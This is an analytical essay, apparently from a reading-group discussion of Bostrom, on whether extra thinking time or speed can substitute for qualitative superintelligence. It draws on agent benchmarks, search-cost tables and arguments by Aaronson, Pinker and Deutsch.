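In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose slowing machines down as a safety measure, for example by limiting their operations per second to a human level. They warn that a slowed machine could still be qualitatively superintelligent. One of their examples is a machine with 10 gigabytes of storage, which could store Wikipedia and so have direct access to all human knowledge. On the curve test, this is mostly a speed advantage, because a person can look up the same articles, just more slowly.

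Bostrom's definitions leave out a machine that is slower than a person but better, because he requires a quality superintelligence to be at least as fast as a human. A machine that took 50 years to find a proof that no person would ever find would not qualify. Its curve would lie to the right of the human one and end higher.

An agent that leads at small budgets and trails at large ones is fast, but its best work is worse, at least over the range researchers have measured. METR's agents showed this pattern against people. In *PaperBench* (2025), which tested agents on replicating AI research papers, OpenAI's o1 led at first, but its scores mostly levelled off after an hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. The human curve used the best of three attempts at each paper, which favours people. Such an agent is not a speed superintelligence on these tasks, however fast it writes, because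 it can't do all that a person can.

The low ceiling may also come from the time allowed. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write training data for other models. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes. Its score on its weakest group of tasks rose from 0.06 to 0.44.

Agents can also stop too early. In *OWE-Bench*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used a smaller share of its time as the time limit grew, so its curve may be flat partly because it finished early. GLM-5.3 used most of its time and gained equally little, about 11 points over the whole range, which looks more like a limit on its ability.

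### Lifetimes, learning and the missing human data

Human curves end early because even a whole career lasts only about 80,000 hours, and the human data in tests like *PaperBench* cover days at most. Later generations can continue the work from written records, but the curve then describes many people's work rather than one person's.

Extending one person's curve by guesswork is risky because a mind may not keep improving. Vinge thought a weakly superhuman mind would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At a million times human speed, three weeks are about 57,000 years. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of his essay, he writes that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop". Bostrom adds that a brain with limited memory must eventually forget one thing for each new thing it learns, though designers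 of artificial minds could reduce the problem. If they are right, even a person who never aged would reach a limit that a machine with more memory might pass.

People also learn as they work, which changes how their performance improves with time. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents with people in AtCoder's heuristic contests. In one contest, two agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while people kept improving for days and the top ten people eventually overtook both agents. Across seven contests, people gained more from each doubling of their time than from the one before.

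Moving a curve sideways can't turn one that flattens into one that gets steeper, so agents and people differ in more than speed on these tasks. But *When Agents Slow Down* measures agents in tokens and people in hours, so we can't calculate k from its curves. The top ten are also the best of a large field, so their curve is weak evidence of what a typical contestant could do with more time.

Learning makes it harder to decide when to start counting time. An expert's ten hours on a problem follow years of study, and a model's ten minutes follow its training. If "every s" covers all the time a person could spend, it must include three years away from the problem learning another field. So a person who has made no progress for two days may still be far from the limit of what they could achieve with more time.

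A machine has a quality advantage if no person would reach its score, however long they had. No number of human failures can confirm this, though one person reaching the score would disprove it. Failures are stronger evidence when many capable people have worked on the same task for years and their results have stopped improving. It would also be strong evidence if experts could not follow the machine's answer after long study, since Bostrom expects some problems to need concepts too complicated for people "to discover or use effectively". A proof that specialists understand within a week is weaker evidence, because they might have found it themselves with more time.

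When students and machines both score 42 out of 42 at the mathematical olympiad, the contest can compare their speed but can't show which has the higher ceiling. Open-ended tasks, such as making a program faster, leave more room for that difference to appear. Comparing them takes more than one task, because a machine can have a higher ceiling than people in chess and a lower one in research.

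## The argument that thinking time erases the difference

The curve test in the last section assumes that some answers may lie beyond a person's reach however long they work. If extra time could take any mind to any answer, there would be no such answers, and a machine that seemed smarter than people would only be ahead of them. Reasoning models give this idea some support, because they already turn time into better answers. Set out in steps, the argument is:

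1. Longer thinking gives better answers.
2. Higher serial speed allows longer thinking in the same time.
3. So higher speed gives better answers in the same time.
4. Enough thinking reaches any answer that a better mind could reach.
5. So a better mind is only a faster one.

Lie and Wang (2025) advertise the third step for Cerebras in the subtitle of *The Cerebras Scaling Law*, "Faster Inference Is Smarter AI". The step follows from the first two, but it shows only that speed can be partly converted into quality. In the last section's table of invented scores, the fast machine with the low ceiling gained from extra time but never passed 50, so speed helped it without making it as good as a better machine. Only the fourth step, that enough thinking reaches any answer, removes the distinction between speed and quality.

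There is good evidence that extra thinking time can partly make up for a smaller model. Snell and colleagues compared their PaLM 2 model, using extra inference-time compute, with a model about 14 times as large without it. Extra thinking was often the better use of compute when the model had few questions to answer relative to the amount of training. As the number of questions grew, extra thinking remained better mainly on easy questions.

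*LLMs can be faster* (2025), by the writer Gwern Branwen, gives examples from contests. A robot can win at rock-paper-scissors by seeing the opponent's hand a moment before it shows its own, and DeepMind's AlphaStar quickly became superhuman at controlling units in the video game StarCraft. But Gwern adds that a somewhat smarter controller for a robot hand can make up for a lot of lost speed.

### What a person with paper can compute

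The case for the fourth step begins with a note in Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 5* discusses. Bostrom says there that people can solve every computable problem because they can carry out the steps of a Turing machine by hand. If a quality superintelligence is a computer program, a person with enough paper could run the same program and get the same answers, so the two would differ only in speed.

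The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses a similar argument in *The Singularity Is Far*. He points out that above a certain threshold of computational power, every machine can simulate every other, only faster or slower. No machine is therefore as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond the simplest automata. He concludes that people could understand a history made by much faster minds if they played it back "in extreme slow motion".

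David Deutsch, the founder of quantum computing, extends the argument from computation to understanding. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he says that the only hardware limits on human thought are speed and memory, and that people can overcome both by adding the same technology that a faster machine uses. If a talent such as mathematical insight needs a special part of the brain, an artificial device could compute the signals that part would send. Deutsch therefore expects people and human-level AI to be capable of the same thoughts.

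Some members of the reading group object that people make too many mistakes to simulate a Turing machine. If a person gets each step wrong 5% of the time, the chance of getting 100 steps right is only 0.6%. Another member replies that the person can organize the work to resist errors. If mistakes are independent, doing each step five times and keeping the majority result cuts the error rate to about 0.12% per step and raises the chance of getting 100 steps right to 89%. This takes five times as long, so the person can make up for errors by taking more time, as the argument requires.

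### What is possible and what is feasible

A language model with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion operations for each token. A person doing them by hand, at one operation a second without sleeping, would need about 4,400 years to produce a single token and nearly 900 million years to produce a chain of 200,000. The person also wouldn't need to understand the result. The philosopher John Searle made this point with his example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing the language.

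Deutsch accepts part of this. He says many travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* adds that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no person has, and concludes that limits of quantity here amount to limits of quality.

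A simple search shows how large the gap can be. Suppose each step of a proof has ten possible moves, and a machine tests a billion complete candidate proofs a second. Now suppose a better idea leaves only three moves worth trying at each step.

| Steps in the proof | Ten moves per step | Ten moves, 1,000 times faster | Three moves, original speed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 12 days | 17 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
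| 20 | 3,200 years | 3.2 years | 3.5 seconds |
| 30 | 32 trillion years | 32 billion years | 2.4 days |

A thousandfold speed-up lets the machine find proofs that are three steps longer in the same time. It would have to run 70 million times as fast to match the better idea on the 15-step proof, 29 billion times as fast on the 20-step proof and about 5 quadrillion times as fast on the 30-step proof. No fixed speed-up is enough for every proof length, because the speed-up needed keeps growing with difficulty, which is a sign of quality on the curve test.

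Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, imagines a similar case, a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs 1,000 times as fast as the original. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The psychologist Steven Pinker replies that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speed-up would be "a rounding error" in the time needed to find the right one. He thinks success depends on searching the tiny part of the space of theories where true ones are likely to be.

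Aaronson answers that the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, and the speed adds to it. The search example supports both positions. With three possible moves per step, a 40-step proof takes 385 years at the original speed and less than five months at 1,000 times that speed. With ten possible moves per step, the same speed-up makes no practical difference. Aaronson's example is persuasive because speed helps a mind with good ideas a great deal, but it assumes such a mind by starting with Einstein.

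The estimate assumes a thinker that never notices a pattern. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects to arguments from computational complexity because they concern methods that must work on every instance of a problem. An instance may have a regularity that makes it easy, or an approximate answer may be enough. A slow thinker could therefore look for a better idea instead of testing proofs. If finding the idea took a search of 15 steps, the thinker would need about 12 days to find it and 2.4 days to find the 30-step proof, instead of 32 trillion years. This reply works only if the thinker can recognise a useful idea as quickly as it can recognise a finished proof.

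### Plateaus and waiting for evidence

The argument's first step, that longer thinking gives better answers, holds only up to a point in current models, as the measured plateaus show. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses how AI might get from roughly human ability (AGI) to far beyond it (ASI). It accepts that more computation would in theory be enough to reach ASI, but argues that simple methods would soon need an impossible amount of it. It also argues that longer thinking with today's models would not be enough, because their performance levels off fairly quickly. It concludes that the field needs qualitative innovations, though it leaves open whether a large collective of AGIs could become much more intelligent than its members.

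Gwern takes a similar view in a comment on Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025). He compares search at inference time to a stimulant that raises a score at once but "asymptotes hard". If search alone were enough, he argues, programmers would have solved chess in the 1960s, since a computer can easily examine more positions than a grandmaster does, but it is hard to make it examine the right ones.

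A commenter on *Teaching AI to reason* takes the scaling curves as a sign of brute force, because brute-force methods typically improve with the logarithm of compute. In the search example, ten times the compute adds one step to the longest proof the machine can find. But a test whose problems vary widely in difficulty can produce the same curve, so the curve's shape is weak evidence of blind search.

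The argument holds only if the same model keeps improving when it has more time. Newer models often keep improving at budgets where older ones had stopped, but this supports the argument less than it seems to, because developers had changed the models.

The second step, that speed allows longer thinking, is true, but a fast thinker may run out of evidence to think about. Pinker notes that scientists who thought 1,000 times as fast would not make discoveries 1,000 times as fast, because particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data at a rate set by the world. A member of the *Superintelligence 5* group adds that even a very clever drug developer must follow patients for years to learn a drug's long-term effects. Another suggests imagining people sped up tenfold as living in a world where physics runs at a tenth of its normal speed, so that they would wait ten times as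 long for their crops to grow.

Better thinking can reduce the number of observations a scientist needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* is about a world of unusually intelligent people who learn a great deal from a few slow changes in the stars. It illustrates the possibility but isn't evidence of how much a real mind could infer. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that a mind has to reason step by step from some starting point, and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge that came from elsewhere.

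Even a mind that makes perfect use of its data cannot work out some facts. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses the argument that prediction errors build up until extra intelligence is of little use. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, more thinking time would not extend the forecast, and measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend it by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is about ten doublings.

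### Missing concepts and unrecognised answers

The fourth step also fails if a mind lacks a concept that the answer requires. Deutsch mentions the astronomer Martin Rees's idea that aliens might understand something as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that any special hardware the aliens have must be a kind of computer, so people could add an equivalent device to their own brains. But they would then have more than extra time. His reply shows only that people could build or become a better mind, and Bostrom already grants that speed and quality have the same indirect reach.

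Deutsch also guesses that somebody could put a complete human intellect into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. If he is right, the ape's hardware is good enough for quantum mechanics, but no one expects an ape to work out quantum mechanics by thinking for longer, because it lacks the right program. Minds that run on universal hardware can therefore still differ greatly in quality because of their software.

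Deutsch thinks that human software can grow without limit. Patel points out that in one survey, 21–24% of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asks whether these adults could have invented the theory of quantum computing if people are universal explainers. Deutsch answers that, except in cases of brain damage, they lack only knowledge and culture, which they could learn if they wanted to enough. Patel finds it simpler to suppose that people differ in cognitive power, and cites the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. Deutsch replies that such studies can't control for every possible cause. The interview doesn't settle the matter, but it shows how much the fourth step depends on learning.

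In *Why do people think humans are stupid*, one participant offers a related defence, arguing that the only concepts people can't grasp are those too large for their working memory, and that paper or a computer removes this limit for an intelligent and motivated person. Another asks whether the same is true of a person with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. If it is false below some point on the human scale, there could be another such point higher up, though this doesn't prove that there is one.

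A mind may produce the right answer without recognizing it. The 20-step search has 10²⁰ candidates, so a checker that wrongly accepts only one in a million would accept about 100 trillion wrong answers along with the right one. Somebody also has to choose what to compute before the search begins. A member of the *Superintelligence 5* group imagines giving a monkey an unbelievably fast universal computer. The monkey knows it wants bananas but has no idea how to use the computer to get them.

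This objection mostly doesn't apply to formal mathematics. A machine that lists every possible proof in order of length, and checks each one with a program such as Lean, will eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. It needs no insight, and it can't mistake a wrong proof for a right one as long as the checker is sound. The fourth step is therefore true in principle for finding proofs, and fails in practice only because the search takes too long. It is much weaker for a novel or a political strategy, because no program can check whether the work has succeeded.

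### Whether the gain comes from thinking or learning

Self-training is another possible answer to the plateaus. Gwern argues that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce solutions that its developer can strip of dead ends and use to train its successor. He also acknowledges that this training might raise benchmark scores once and then stop helping.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) separates computation used to answer users from computation used for inference during training. Only the first is a case of the same model thinking for longer. When inference is used in training, the model's weights change, and the improvement remains when the new model runs at the old speed.

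If the original model would eventually have found the answer anyway, training on long solutions just saves time, but if it never would have, the training expands what the model can solve. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning often just saves time, while self-play in board games is better evidence that repeated rounds of training can expand what a model can solve.

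Since people learn as they work, a defender of the argument could count all learning as thinking time. The fourth step would then be much more plausible, because a mind could use the time to improve itself. But the conclusion would no longer follow. A mind that spends ten years improving itself has used time to acquire quality, and that quality lets it answer the next question quickly.

A model that keeps notes falls somewhere in between. Its weights stay the same, but if it proves a useful intermediate result and saves it, later chains of thought can start from there. Unlike a gain from training, this gain would be lost if the notes were deleted.

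### How much of quality was speed to begin with

The distinction may be less sharp than Bostrom's definitions suggest, because some of what people call quality could be speed. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker describes general intelligence, the common factor in IQ scores, as an overall measure of the brain's processing efficiency, which reflects things like how fast neurons transmit signals and how much neural tissue there is. On this account, a person who seems more insightful may partly be getting through more steps in the same time. Pinker thinks the measure has no bearing on AI, though.

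Working memory may be an example. A member of the *Superintelligence 5* group speculates that the brain may try every ordering of the items it holds in mind. Five items have 120 orderings and nine have 362,880, so a mind that held nine would do about 3,000 times as much work on each thought. It would notice connections that a five-item mind missed, and an observer would see this as a difference in quality. A five-item mind could go through the same orderings on paper, but it would take about 3,000 times as long.

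Better algorithms can also look like speed. Sorting n items by comparing every pair takes about n² steps, while a good method takes about n log n. The good method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million. Another member of the group points out that searching a space of designs or theorems faster could be indistinguishable from thinking better. A third replies that steady gains in speed shorten every task gradually, while a gain in quality can suddenly make a particular task much quicker.

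*Are Human Brains Universal* goes furthest, suggesting that human civilisation can solve the same problems as a superintelligence, only less efficiently. Aaronson doesn't accept that better thinking is only a matter of calculation speed or memory. By superintelligence he means something that is to the mathematician John von Neumann "in understanding and insight as von Neumann was to an average person". He gives no way to measure this, and on his own account of computation, a slower machine could simulate everything von Neumann's brain did. The two views are compatible if insight is a better way of choosing steps, since a slower machine would then have to simulate how von Neumann chose his steps as well as run longer to make up for his speed.

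Kidd's post applies Bostrom's terms to reasoning models. It starts from a scenario in which a company trains a human-level AI and then runs several hundred million copies of it on the same computers. Kidd thought this less likely if such systems cost as much to run as o3, about $3,000 per task. He therefore became somewhat less worried about speed and collective superintelligence, and slightly more worried about qualitative superintelligence, at least for the first human-level systems.

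This way of sorting models depends on the price of running them as well as on how well they think. Kidd also wrote that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $3,000 now would cost $30 in two years, and the same model would become a candidate for speed or collective superintelligence.

The ambiguity of the word "intelligence" adds to the difficulty. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) finds three meanings of it in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most of the mental tasks that people do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. If intelligence is a single quantity, there could be one exchange rate between speed and quality, but if it is a collection of separate abilities, each has its own rate. A model might then gain a lot from extra speed in formal mathematics, where it can check its own work, and almost nothing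 in ranking stocks.
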